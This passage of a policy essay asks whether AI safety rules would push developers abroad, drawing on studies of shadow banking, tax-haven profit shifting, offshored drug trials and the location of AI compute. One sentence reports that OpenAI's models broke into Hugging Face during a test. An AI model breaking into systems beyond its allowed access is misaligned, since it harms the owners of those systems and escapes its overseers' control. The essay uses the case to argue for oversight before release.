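But technology also helped shadow banks grow. Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest than others, or $420 to $480 a year on a $300,000 mortgage, and customers apparently paid it for better service. Buchak and colleagues estimate that regulation accounted for about 60% of shadow banks' growth and technology for about 30%. These shares come from a model of the mortgage market and change with its assumptions. Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’* gives 55% and 35%, from a 2017 draft.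 The comparison between areas is firmer evidence that regulation moved some of the lending.

Irani, Iyer and colleagues traced who held shares in large American corporate loans between 1992 and 2015 and found a similar pattern, with banks short of capital passing their shares on to non-banks.

### The head offices that stayed

Moving a bank's headquarters is a much bigger step than moving its loans. HSBC moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to London in 1993, after it bought Britain's Midland Bank. In April 2015 it announced a review of whether to move again. Britain charged large banks a levy on their worldwide balance sheets, which cost HSBC more than $1 billion a year although it earned most of its profits in Asia. Britain was also about to make banks separate their retail business from their investment banking.

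Hong Kong was the obvious alternative, but HSBC's assets of about $2.4 trillion were roughly eight times the city's annual economic output, so it was doubtful whether Hong Kong could have rescued the bank in a crisis. Moving would also have meant a new lead supervisor and closer exposure to politics in Beijing. In February 2016 the board voted unanimously to stay in London, citing its standing as a financial centre and its skilled workforce. The board also decided to stop reviewing the question every three years.

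HSBC may have benefited from the threat. In July 2015, three months into the review, the British government announced that it would lower the levy in stages and, from 2021, charge it only on banks' British balance sheets. Other banks had also lobbied for this, and the government introduced a new tax on bank profits at the same time, so it is hard to say how much HSBC's review contributed.

UBS's dispute with Switzerland is a harder test because much more money is at stake. In March 2023, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over its failing rival Credit Suisse, with public guarantees and emergency loans from the central bank. The merged bank's assets were about twice the size of the Swiss economy. To avoid having to rescue a bank that large, the government proposed in June 2025 that UBS fully back its foreign subsidiaries with its own capital. The government estimated that UBS would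 need up to $26 billion more of the most expensive kind of capital, an increase UBS called extreme.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that UBS's chairman, Colm Kelleher, had discussed moving the bank to the United States with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In public, UBS kept saying that it wanted to remain a global bank based in Switzerland. In December Swiss lawmakers from several parties suggested a compromise that would let UBS meet up to half of the requirement with debt that absorbs losses in a crisis, which is a cheaper form of capital.

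Under the government's timetable, the requirement would start in 2028 at the earliest and phase in over seven years, so as of late 2026 UBS hasn't had to meet it. The bank is still in Zurich. This gives UBS a long time to lobby for a weaker rule before it needs to decide whether to leave.

Two very large banks are too few to establish a general rule, but they show why a head office is harder to move than a loan. A bank can record a new loan in its Dublin subsidiary instead of its London one at almost no cost, and the borrower may hardly notice. But to move its head office, it needs a supervisor willing to take responsibility for the whole group, a central bank able to lend to it in an emergency, and thousands of experienced staff.

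### Which parts of an AI company resemble a loan?

The closest equivalent to a loan is a training run on rented chips, like the Chinese companies' runs in Malaysia. But a bank can book a billion pounds of loans in Dublin without building anything there, whereas a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips and the electricity to power them. Training a model or serving it to customers can move as easily as a loan only if a suitable data centre already exists and has room.

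If a safety rule made a regulated developer's models slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse requests, some customers would try a rival outside the rule, much as British companies went to foreign branches when their own banks cut back lending. AI customers would have more reason to hesitate than borrowers did, because £1 million is worth the same from any bank, but a weaker model may not do the job. The British leakage also depended on a gap in the rule, which exempted foreign branches lending in London itself. A law that covers every model sold in a jurisdiction, wherever the developer is based, would not leave that gap.

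AI developers might follow a pattern like the one in eastern Europe when they release models. If the law required lengthy testing before a release in California or Europe, a developer might first try the model on users in countries without that requirement.

The research organisation is more like a bank's head office. Its people are used to working together, and its investors, suppliers and government know them. A bank's legal seat helps determine its supervisor and central bank, so changing it is a serious matter. An AI company could change its state or country of incorporation much more easily, but it often wouldn't escape a safety law by doing so.

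The figure of one third doesn't carry over to AI, because catastrophic risk doesn't add up the way loans do. If outsiders replace a third of the lending that a rule removes, total lending still falls by two thirds of the amount removed. But if a rule stopped four developers from releasing a model that could help make a biological weapon, and a fifth released one anyway, the public might be hardly any safer. For a risk like that, which developers leave the rule's reach matters more than how much activity leaves. For more ordinary harms, such as frequent small cyberattacks, the share of activity outside the rule is a better guide.

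A more basic objection to the comparison is that governments support banks. They insure deposits, central banks lend to banks in trouble, and investors expect a rescue if a very large bank fails. This support lets banks borrow cheaply, and debt funds about 90% of their assets, according to *Which Banks are (Over) Levered?* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2020). Irani and colleagues list public guarantees among the reasons why capital from owners may cost a bank more than debt. A higher capital requirement therefore reduces the benefit banks get from a subsidy, which gives them a strong reason to avoid the requirement. AI developers have no insured deposits, and a duty to test models or report incidents does not take cheap funding away from them. Because of this difference, a mild safety rule would probably shift less activity than the banking studies suggest.

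Government support also affected where the lending could go. According to Chicago Booth, the online mortgage lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that back much of the American mortgage market. Without that backing, the online lenders could hardly have taken so much business from the banks.

For head offices, the objection has the opposite implication, because the caution of HSBC and UBS may make AI laboratories look less likely to move than they are. The two banks needed a state that could rescue them, and few states are rich enough to rescue a bank of that size. An AI company doesn't need a central bank to rescue it, so it has one less reason to stay at home.

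## Do tax havens attract real work or only profits?

A multinational company can cut its tax bill by recording its profits in a country with a lower tax rate, without moving its head office, factories or staff. Economists call this profit shifting. Research on these companies helps distinguish moves on paper from moves of actual work, and an AI developer could attempt either.

### How the profit moves while the engineers stay

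Suppose a company's engineers write a program in a country that taxes profits at 25%. The program earns $100 million in profit a year, so the company owes $25 million in tax. It could lower that bill in four steps.

1. It sets up a subsidiary in a tax haven, where the rate is, say, 5%, and sells the subsidiary the rights to the program.
2. The subsidiary licenses the program back to the company for a royalty of $80 million a year.
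3. The company deducts the royalty as a business expense. Its taxable profit at home falls to $20 million, and it owes $5 million there.
4. The subsidiary owes the haven 5% of $80 million, or $4 million.

The group now pays $9 million a year instead of $25 million. Its engineers sit at the same desks, and its customers notice nothing.

The sale is the difficult step, because if the subsidiary paid full value for the program, the company would make a large taxable gain at home and lose much of the benefit. Tax authorities therefore insist on an "arm's length" price, the price two unrelated companies would have agreed. But companies seldom sell their most valuable software or patents to outsiders, so a tax inspector often has no real price to compare with.

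### A third of foreign profits

In *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2022), Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated how much profit moves this way by comparing profits with wages in each haven, separately for foreign-owned and local companies. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned companies recorded $8 of pre-tax profit for every $1 they paid in wages, while local companies recorded about 68 cents. In Britain, which is not a haven, foreign-owned companies recorded 26 cents. Taken at face value, these figures mean that foreign-owned companies made about thirty times as much profit per dollar of wages in Ireland as in Britain.

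Tørsløv and colleagues assumed that, without profit shifting, foreign-owned companies in a haven would make the same profit per dollar of wages as local ones. In Ireland, this assumption counts 68 cents of the $8 in profit per dollar of wages as ordinary and the other $7.32 as shifted. By this measure, shifted profits across all the havens came to $616 billion, or 36% of the $1.7 trillion that multinationals earned outside their home countries. American companies shifted more than half of their foreign profits, and other companies about a quarter.

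The assumption is questionable because foreign-owned companies may be larger than local ones or use more machinery. When Tørsløv and colleagues varied their assumptions, the estimate ranged from 22% to 43%. They also got a similar total, $646 billion, by adding up the unusually large royalties, fees and interest payments that flowed into havens. Research there doesn't explain the high profits either, since only 8% of the research staff at American companies' foreign subsidiaries worked in havens in 2014.

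Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, applied the same method to later years. They estimate that the share was 34% in 2023, or about $1 trillion, before the global minimum tax began. The share had peaked just before an American tax reform took effect in 2018, and American companies account for all of the decline since.

### Counting the same profit twice

Critics have challenged the data behind such estimates. *Double counting accounting* (Blouin and Robinson, 2020) explains how the main American survey of multinationals can count the same profit twice. In its example, a Dutch subsidiary earns $45 from its own business and owns a German subsidiary that earns $280. The Dutch company reports $325 because it includes the German company's profit, and the German company reports the $280 again. The total is $605, although the two companies earned only $325.

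Companies often put a haven subsidiary at the top of such a chain, so much of the duplicated profit appears in havens. In 2016, income from owning other subsidiaries made up 67% of the foreign net income in the survey. The economist Kimberly Clausing estimated that profit shifting cost the United States 30% to 45% of its corporate tax revenue in 2012. Blouin and Robinson removed the duplicates from her estimate and got 4% to 8%.

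Tørsløv and colleagues reply that they use a different measure of profit, which excludes income from owning other companies and so doesn't count anything twice. They seem to be right, since Blouin and Robinson themselves call the measure conceptually similar to the one they recommend. However, the two measures give very different figures for some countries, such as the Netherlands.

Another of their criticisms is harder to dismiss. Some European havens report less profit from American subsidiaries than the American statistics show, and Tørsløv and colleagues raise the havens' figures to match. Blouin and Robinson suspect that accounting methods may explain part of the gap. Without this adjustment, the estimate falls to $507 billion, or about 30% of foreign profits.

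Studies of individual companies' accounts usually find less profit shifting. In a typical result, a country that cuts its tax rate by 10 percentage points attracts only 8% more reported profit. But many havens don't publish company accounts, and Tørsløv and colleagues could trace only 17% of multinationals' profits in the database that most of these studies use. For Apple in 2016, the database showed €2 billion of its €55.3 billion worldwide profit.

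The exact share is therefore still disputed, but on any of these figures, profits are much more mobile than researchers. Even after their correction, Blouin and Robinson find that about 35% of American multinationals' foreign profits were in a handful of havens in 2013, compared with 8% of their research staff in havens in 2014.

### What happened when Puerto Rico lost its tax break

Havens can still affect real work, including work in other countries. The best evidence comes from Puerto Rico, an American territory that US tax law treats as a foreign country. For decades, American companies paid almost no federal tax on the profits of their Puerto Rican subsidiaries. Drug companies could develop a medicine on the mainland, deduct the research costs there, and assign the patent to a subsidiary on the island.

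A US corporate tax break brought some jobs to Puerto Rico, but not many for what it cost. NBER's *Economic Effects of Repealing the US Possessions Corporation Tax Credit* reports that a year before the repeal, the tax break cost more than all the wages the companies' subsidiaries paid on the island. Those subsidiaries employed only about 1.6% of their parent companies' workers.

In 1996 Congress voted to phase out the tax break over ten years. Suárez Serrato (2018), in *Unintended Consequences of Eliminating Tax Havens*, compared the companies that lost it with similar companies that had never had it. The first group's effective tax rate rose by about 5 to 6 percentage points relative to the second's. The first group cut its worldwide investment by 10%, raised the foreign share of that investment by 12%, and cut its American jobs by 6.7%. Mainland areas with more of these companies had slower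 job growth, and the difference was still visible 15 years later.

A tax change in Puerto Rico could reduce jobs on the mainland because the haven had lowered the tax on mainland investment. In the software example, shifting profits cuts the tax on $100 million from $25 million to $9 million. If the company expands at home, earns another $10 million and shifts the same proportion of it, it keeps $9.1 million after tax. Without the haven it keeps $7.5 million, so some expansions are no longer worth making and a site abroad may be more attractive. Suárez Serrato draws on an older idea in tax economics, that companies adjust their accounts first and change what they produce only when accounting no longer helps.

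The comparison is fairly convincing because the two groups of companies followed similar trends before 1996. But Puerto Rico was an unusual haven. Companies could bring profits home from it immediately without paying US tax, while they avoided the tax on profits in other havens only while the money stayed abroad. They had no close substitute for Puerto Rico, and they didn't expand in other havens afterwards. The results therefore apply to a crackdown that stops companies from shifting profits on paper, and many crackdowns don't do that.

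The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. Marginal Revolution's *Is eliminating corporate tax havens such a good idea?* (2018) quoted an earlier draft in which domestic investment fell by 38% and the companies cut a million jobs. The abstract of the 2019 revision contains neither figure. Other research still supports the direction of the effect. Michel, in *Domestic Benefits from Foreign Tax Havens*, quotes a 2004 working paper by Desai, Foley and Hines, which found that companies opening operations in a haven also expanded in nearby countries with higher taxes.

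### The companies that tried to become Irish

Companies can move their legal seat on paper too. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, several American companies set up a new parent company in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, which had no corporate income tax, and made the old company its subsidiary. The United States taxed American companies on their worldwide profits but foreign companies only on their US profits, so the new parent could save a lot of tax. Marples and Gravelle (2021), in *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers*, report that these "inversions" involved "little to no shift in actual economic activity".

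Congress responded in 2004 with a law that still treated a foreign parent as American for tax purposes if the old company's shareholders owned at least 80% of it, unless the group did substantial business in its new home country. Companies could no longer avoid American tax status by setting up an empty office in Bermuda, so they began to merge with real foreign businesses large enough to bring the old shareholders' stake below 80%. Medtronic, which makes medical devices, took an Irish legal seat in 2015 by buying Covidien but kept its operational headquarters in Minnesota.

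Pfizer, the New York drugmaker, agreed to a much larger deal, a $160 billion merger with Ireland-based Allergan that would have moved Pfizer's legal seat to Ireland, according to Fortune's *Pfizer and Allergan Scrap $160 Billion Deal* (2016). Pfizer's shareholders would have owned about 56% of the combined company, well under the limit.

On April 4, 2016, the US Treasury, which had already tightened its rules twice, added a new one for foreign companies that had grown through a series of American acquisitions. The government could now ignore the American assets such a company had acquired in the previous three years (Terry 2016, *Pfizer Formally Calls Off $160 Billion Allergan Deal*). Allergan had grown mostly through such acquisitions.

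A simplified calculation shows why this mattered. If an American company worth $56 billion merges with a foreign one worth $44 billion, the American shareholders own 56% of the result. But if $32 billion of the foreign company's value comes from recent American acquisitions, only the other $12 billion counts under the new rules. The American stake becomes 56 ÷ 68, or 82%, and the merged company is American for tax purposes wherever it is legally based. FDAnews' *Pfizer, Allergan Kill Megamerger Over Tax Regulations* (2016) reports that the rules would have made the Pfizer-Allergan merger domestic for tax purposes too. The two companies abandoned it in less than 48 hours.

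The Treasury removed the tax advantage without a new law from Congress. Pfizer was still free to merge or to register in Dublin, but it stayed in New York.

### What would an AI company gain by moving on paper?

Tørsløv and colleagues list algorithms among the assets that companies move to tax havens, and developers could do the same with model weights. A developer in San Francisco could sell its best model's weights to an Irish subsidiary and pay a royalty to use them. Once the developer was profitable, this might save it a great deal of tax.

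Its duties under California's SB 53 would stay the same, because they fall on the company that trains the model, whoever owns the weights afterwards. Having the subsidiary collect customers' payments wouldn't reduce them, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. The European duties apply to companies that offer their models in the EU, so moving its legal seat to Nevada or Bermuda wouldn't remove those either.

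Companies can escape tax on paper more easily than safety regulation because profit has no obvious location. When people in five countries develop and sell a product, accountants have to decide how much of the profit to assign to each country, and the company can influence the split by setting the prices its subsidiaries charge each other. A training run takes place in particular data centres under the direction of particular people, and a royalty contract doesn't move them.

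A developer might still be able to avoid a badly drafted safety law without moving its work. If Delaware regulated only AI companies incorporated in Delaware, a developer could reincorporate in Texas, as Tesla did, and keep its laboratory in California. Foreign banks in London had a similar choice between a subsidiary and a branch. If a law placed its duties on the owner of the model's weights, the developer could transfer ownership to a subsidiary with no staff to test the model and very little money to pay a fine.

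Lawmakers can close these gaps much as Congress and the Treasury did with inversions, by tying the law to facts that are harder for companies to change. The American rule on rented chips, for example, already depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered.

If Suárez Serrato is right, though, stopping companies from avoiding a rule on paper puts more pressure on them to cut or move real work. A developer that can't avoid a rule through its legal structure has to comply, do less in that place or move something real. The companies that lost the Puerto Rican tax break faced a substantial cost, since an extra 5 percentage points of tax on $1 billion of profit is $50 million a year. They invested less and made a larger share of their investments abroad, but most of their American jobs stayed. A disclosure law like SB 53 costs a large developer far less, so it should have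 a smaller effect on where the developer hires and builds.

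## What happened when drug trials went abroad?

A drug company can test a medicine on people in Peru and sell it in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the tests were good enough. An AI developer could likewise train a model in one country and sell it in another. Drug trials are a closer comparison to this than bank loans or shifted profits, because regulators in the country where the product is sold also judge work done abroad.

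Trials come in three main phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to a small group, usually healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in patients, and phase 3 tests it in a much larger group. If sponsors (the companies or universities responsible for trials) went abroad mainly to escape supervision, one would expect phase 1 trials to move first, because they may be the first time anyone takes the drug.

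### How the FDA judges a trial it never authorised

Federal law bans shipping unapproved drugs between American states. To run a trial in the United States, a sponsor gets an exemption by filing an investigational new drug application, or IND, and the FDA has 30 days to object. The ban doesn't apply in foreign countries, so a trial held entirely abroad doesn't need an IND. The FDA may not learn about the trial until the sponsor asks to sell the drug.

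At that point the sponsor has to satisfy a federal regulation, 21 CFR 312.120. The FDA says a foreign study must have followed good clinical practice, including approval by an independent ethics committee and informed consent from participants. According to an FDA presentation, the agency should also be able to validate the data through an onsite inspection if necessary. The sponsor must also submit much of what an IND would have contained, such as the investigators' qualifications and a detailed summary of the study plan.

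Good clinical practice is a standard for designing, running, recording and reporting trials so that the data are credible and the participants are safe. Regulators and drug companies from the EU, Japan and the United States agreed on a common guideline in 1996, and China's regulator joined the body responsible for it in 2017. One trial that meets the standard can therefore support applications in several large markets, so sponsors have a commercial reason to follow it wherever they run trials.

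Under the FDA's old rule, a foreign study had to follow either the 1989 Declaration of Helsinki, an ethical code for medical research, or local law, whichever protected participants better (Federal Register, 2008). Relias Media's *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* reports that health advocates thought the change weakened ethical protections.

If an inspection goes badly, the FDA can disregard the data from one participant, one site or a whole trial, and it doesn't need legal power over the foreign clinic to do so. A phase 3 trial can take years, so losing its data may cost a sponsor far more than a fine would.

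### Why sponsors went abroad

The fullest count comes from *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It covers the drugs and biological products that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. Of the 121 applications, 97 (80%) included foreign data, and only 10 relied on foreign data alone. Foreign sites enrolled 78% of all participants, but one very large Swedish trial raised that figure. For drugs alone, it was 57%.

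The inspector general also cites a 2009 analysis by Glickman and colleagues, who found that the 20 largest American drug companies were running a third of their trials entirely abroad. But foreign trials were often in places with strict rules of their own. Western Europe had 60% of the foreign sites in the inspector general's count.

Thiers's 2006 thesis, *The globalization of clinical drug development*, put emerging countries' participation in trials at only 13%, but found it was growing by 23% a year. Western Europe's participation was shrinking by 8% a year, and North America's was roughly stable. The emerging countries mostly joined large, late-stage trials that ran in more than five countries. A later study, *Global migration of clinical research during the era of trial registration*, also found phase 1 trials underrepresented there compared with phase 3. If sponsors had mainly wanted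 to escape supervision, emerging countries should have had a larger share of early-stage trials than of late-stage ones.

Late-stage trials need a lot of patients. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* (Kermanimojarad, 2020) reviews the literature and argues that trials moved abroad more because patients were hard to find at home than because of cost. The two reasons are hard to separate, because a trial that recruits its patients sooner also costs less and gets the drug to market earlier. *Current globalization of drug interventional clinical trials* (Jeong, Sohn and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that companies could finish phase 3 trials up to six or seven months sooner in low-cost countries. For a drug that sells $1 billion a year, six months of sales is about $500 million.

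Jeong and colleagues also compared the 30 countries with the most trials between 2011 and 2013. Health spending, human capital, economic freedom and the protection of intellectual property together accounted for about 64% of the variation in the number of trials. None of these directly measures how strict a country's drug regulator is, so the study can't rule out that lax rules mattered. But five rich countries (the United States, Germany, France, Canada and Britain) hosted 51% of the trials.

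### Europe's new rules for trials

In 2001 the EU adopted the Clinical Trials Directive, which member states were supposed to apply from May 2004. It required sponsors to get approval from both a regulator and an ethics committee in each country where a trial would run. Before then, German sponsors had only needed to notify the authorities of a trial, and Britain had required neither approval nor notification for trials on healthy volunteers. Notifications in Germany rose steeply in the months before the change, as sponsors hurried to file under the old system.

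The European Commission's *Impact assessment report on the revision of the “Clinical Trials Directive” 2001/20/EC* (2012) reports that companies needed about twice as many staff to handle authorisations under the new procedure. The average wait between finishing a trial's plan and enrolling the first patient rose by 90%, to 152 days. Trial applications across the EU fell from 5,028 in 2007 to 4,400 in 2010. CMAJ's *Europe proposes laxer regulation of clinical trials* (2012) puts the 2011 figure at 3,800, 24% below 2007.

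The timing makes this a less clear case of regulation driving research away than it looks. *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann, 2012) reports that applications had risen from 3,969 in 2005 to 5,028 in 2007, when the directive was already in force in most of the EU. An earlier study for the Commission found no significant change in the total number of applications between 2003 and 2007, and a 10.5% increase in those from companies.

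Hartmann followed six large countries from 2001 to 2009. The table gives the average yearly change in applications, separating companies from non-commercial sponsors such as universities.

| | All trials | Companies | Non-commercial sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | +5.0% | +1.3% | +13.0% |
| Spain | +2.5% | +3.1% | +0.7% |
| Netherlands | −1.9% | −2.0% | −1.9% |
| Germany | −2.3% | no data | no data |
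| France | −3.0% | −2.8% | −3.4% |
| United Kingdom | −5.3% | −0.4% | −15.2% |

Britain lost the most, and most of the loss came from universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Their applications fell from an average of 592 a year before the directive to 256 after it, while companies' fell from 656 to 576. Italy had to apply the same directive, but its academic trials multiplied after it waived their fees and taxed drug companies' promotional budgets to pay for independent research.

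The Commission called the directive an important cause but concluded that it would be wrong to blame it alone. It suspected that companies were taking trials to cheaper countries but admitted it had no final proof. Non-commercial sponsors usually couldn't go abroad, and the Commission wrote that their trials were "simply not being performed". Hartmann likewise warns that comparing trials before and after the directive can't rule out other causes. Trials were growing much faster in Asia at the time for reasons unrelated to European law.

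The clearest effect of the directive was that some sponsors did less research. The evidence that others moved their research is much weaker. In AI, an expensive approval procedure might also lead a university group or a small company to do less research, while a company that could afford to move could often afford the procedure too. The possible loss of research is one reason to exempt small developers, as California does with its revenue threshold.

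The EU replaced the directive with a regulation that has applied since January 2022 and lets sponsors file one application for several countries. Even so, IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) reports that Europe has continued to lose ground. The rules may never have been the main problem, or trials may not readily return once sponsors have built teams elsewhere.

### Early trials in Australia and China

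Phase 1 trials need few patients, so a shortage of patients can't explain as much of their move abroad. Lighter procedures do seem to matter here. Australia lets most sponsors start a trial by notifying the national regulator, whose role is largely administrative, while local ethics committees review the science and ethics (Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *HHS Budget Hearings Offer Rare Opportunity to Reform FDA*, which recommends that America copy the system). HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US government's plan to bring early trials back, says that Australian trials can begin less than 70 days after the sponsor submits a final plan.

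Australia also gives small companies a generous tax refund on research spending, so its appeal can't be attributed to light regulation alone. Its system isn't clearly less safe, either. The IFP, an American think tank, says it makes trials quicker and cheaper while preserving safety.

The FDA's review accounts for little of the American delay. It takes 30 days, which HHS describes as comparable to China and Australia. But sponsors take an average of 380 days from asking for a preliminary meeting with the FDA to filing the application, partly because they don't know what data the agency wants and prepare too much. Ethics reviews and contract negotiations with hospitals can then add as much as 13 months. HHS thinks clearer requirements alone could save sponsors 6 to 12 months. If that is right, vague rules can delay a company more than the formal approval does, and the government can clarify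 them without lowering the standard.

China's rise has been much bigger. Its share of phase 1 trials overtook that of the United States in 2021, and in 2024 it registered more than 7,100 trials of all kinds, 39% of the world total. In April 2026 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that China had been starting four times as many phase 1 trials as the United States, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). Makary said that getting from the first request for FDA advice to permission to begin took about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China.

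However, IQVIA attributes China's growth largely to trials that small biotech companies and individual researchers run only in China. Most of this growth is therefore displacement, not relocation. Chinese companies now develop more drugs, and foreign companies buy the rights to them, in deals that HHS values at more than $137 billion in 2025. Quick approvals have probably helped, but so have years of government investment. HHS also says China's flexible route for trials started by researchers involves some tradeoffs in oversight and quality control.

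Most American drug companies haven't relocated, but the prospect of losing early trials to other countries has now led the government to revise its procedures. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, a senior official, writes that phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China. The FDA plans a pilot in which outside institutions, such as university hospitals, help sponsors prepare and review their applications. It intends to choose these institutions by the end of 2026 and take the first applications in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026).

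### Who checked the foreign sites?

The FDA rarely used its right to inspect trial sites. For the applications approved in fiscal year 2008, it inspected 45 of 6,485 foreign sites (0.7%) and 102 of 5,459 American ones (1.9%). It inspected no sites in 52 of the 72 countries that took part, including Peru, which had 13,628 participants, more than all but three other countries.

The FDA's checks were stronger than these percentages suggest. Its staff preferred to inspect sites with many participants, and they reviewed the data from every application, whether or not anyone had visited the clinic. If the FDA had picked foreign sites at random, a trial with 60 of them would have had about a one in three chance of at least one visit (1 − 0.993^60 ≈ 0.34). But if one site had falsified its records, that site would still have had a 99.3% chance of not being visited. Reviewers relied mainly on sponsors'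 assurances to judge whether investigators had followed good clinical practice.

An earlier inspector general's report had estimated the overall inspection rate at about 1% for 2000 to 2005, so 2008 was not an unusually bad year. The FDA accepted the 2010 recommendations, which included inspecting trials in more countries and sharing inspection plans with foreign regulators. Newer official figures cover where trials are held more than how often anyone inspects them, and Cooley was still quoting the inspector general's count of foreign sites in July 2026. Mikhail concedes that the FDA's ability to oversee safety "diminishes when trials move overseas".

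An inspection can have large consequences when it does happen. In 2014 French inspectors visited GVK Biosciences, a company in Hyderabad that tested whether generic medicines behave in the body like the originals. They found that staff had manipulated heart recordings over at least five years. In January 2015 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending around 700 forms and strengths of medicines that depended on the company's studies, although it had no evidence that any of them had harmed a patient. European regulators could take the products off their own market without having to punish anyone in India.

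That power gives less protection to the people in the trial. During a 1996 meningitis epidemic in Kano, Nigeria, Pfizer ran a trial with about 200 children, giving half an antibiotic called Trovan and the other half an established drug. Eleven children died, and others were left with serious disabilities. Families alleged that Pfizer had never told them the treatment was experimental and had given the comparison group too low a dose. Pfizer denied wrongdoing and blamed the disease. The FDA later approved Trovan for adults but never for children, but that decision came too late to protect the children in the Kano trial.

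The families sued in American courts, and in January 2009 a federal appeals court allowed their case to go ahead. In *Globalized Clinical Trials and Informed Consent*, Annas (2009) discusses the international ethical codes the court relied on and calls for more effective rules to protect people in foreign trials. Pfizer settled with Kano's state government that year for $75 million.

### What could a regulator check in a foreign AI laboratory?

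Governments that control access to a large market can regulate work done abroad, but only as far as they can check that work. A clinic in Lima follows standards written partly in Washington because its sponsor wants to sell the drug in the United States, and moving the trial to Bogotá wouldn't change that. Governments can set similar conditions on the sale of AI models, and the EU already does.

In some ways AI would be easier to check than drug trials. A regulator with access to a finished model could test it repeatedly without visiting the data centre, whereas the FDA can't repeat a trial with 5,000 patients. There are also far fewer places to inspect. The FDA had almost 12,000 sites to choose from for a single year's approvals, while Brookings counts only five to eight companies covered by California's law. A regulator could visit all of them every year if their host countries allowed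 it.

But tests on the finished model would not show a regulator whether the developer protected the weights from theft, what dangerous behaviour it noticed during training, or how it responded. To learn this, the regulator would depend on the developer's records unless it had inspectors inside the company. AI also lacks an equivalent of good clinical practice, so a developer that satisfies one regulator may have to produce different evidence for another.

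Drugs and AI models differ mainly in when they can do harm. An unsafe drug can injure the people in a trial, but it can't spread to the rest of the population, so a regulator that blocks its sale prevents most of the damage. A model may be dangerous while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a rule about what OpenAI could sell would not have stopped them.

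A drug company also earns little from a new medicine until it can sell or license it. An AI developer, however, can benefit from an unreleased model for months by using it internally to write code and run experiments. If the law applied only at the point of sale, a regulator might not know that the model existed, just as the FDA may not know about an early drug trial abroad.

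## How quickly can chips and power be found elsewhere?

An AI developer that trains a frontier model abroad needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips there and enough electricity to run them. Most of the data centres that have both are in the United States.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the AI clusters that Epoch AI tracked, and China had 15%. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* drew on customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The two estimates use different methods, so the slightly lower American share doesn't show that chips are leaving.

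Ownership of compute doesn't show where it is located. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The share located in the United States is nearly the same, but that is a coincidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the big American cloud companies often build abroad. If Microsoft fills a data centre in Sweden, the American share rises by ownership but not by location.

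The company that uses the chips may not own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains. A developer that rents chips can't ship them abroad, but it could sign a contract to use the same cloud company's data centre in another country, without either company changing its nationality.

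Few foreign sites are large enough to interest a frontier developer. In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed 96 large AI data centres, most of them American. The largest, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, is in New Carlisle, Indiana, and can supply 1,037 megawatts (MW) to its computing equipment. The largest listed outside the United States is DayOne Nusajaya, in Johor, Malaysia, with 473 MW. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%.

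OpenAI's compute drew about 1,900 MW at the end of 2025, so the company would have needed roughly four sites like Nusajaya to house it. A single training run is much easier to place. Nusajaya's chips are equivalent to about 584,000 H100s. If a developer could rent all of them, and each H100 equivalent sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run would pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about five days.

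Finding a site with room is harder. *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026) reports that only 0.7% of Johor's rentable data centre capacity was vacant in the first half of 2026. The new American limits on Chinese customers may free some space there, but a developer that wanted a gigawatt (1,000 MW) would probably have to wait for someone to build it.

### What a year's delay costs

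How long a developer would wait for chips and power, and how much the wait would cost, depends on the country. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), presents a financial model comparing ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. The model covers twelve years of operation at a hypothetical 100 MW data centre filled with Nvidia GB200 chips.

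For each country, they estimated taxes, the cost of equipment, construction, electricity, maintenance and staff, and how long the data centre would take to open. They assumed that a GB200 would rent for $10 an hour at first and for less as newer chips came out, that 70% of the capacity would be in use, and that the owner would replace the chips every four years. They also discounted future income at about 6% a year after inflation, so $1.06 next year is worth $1 today.

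On these assumptions, an American data centre is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much various setbacks would reduce that value.

| Setback for a 100 MW data centre in the United States | Value lost |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million (5.5%) |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax breaks disappear | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | about $178 million |
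| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Cheap electricity doesn't help much because electricity accounts for less than 5% of revenue under the model's main assumptions. Cheap land and labour don't help much either, because about 80% of the upfront spending goes on computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere.

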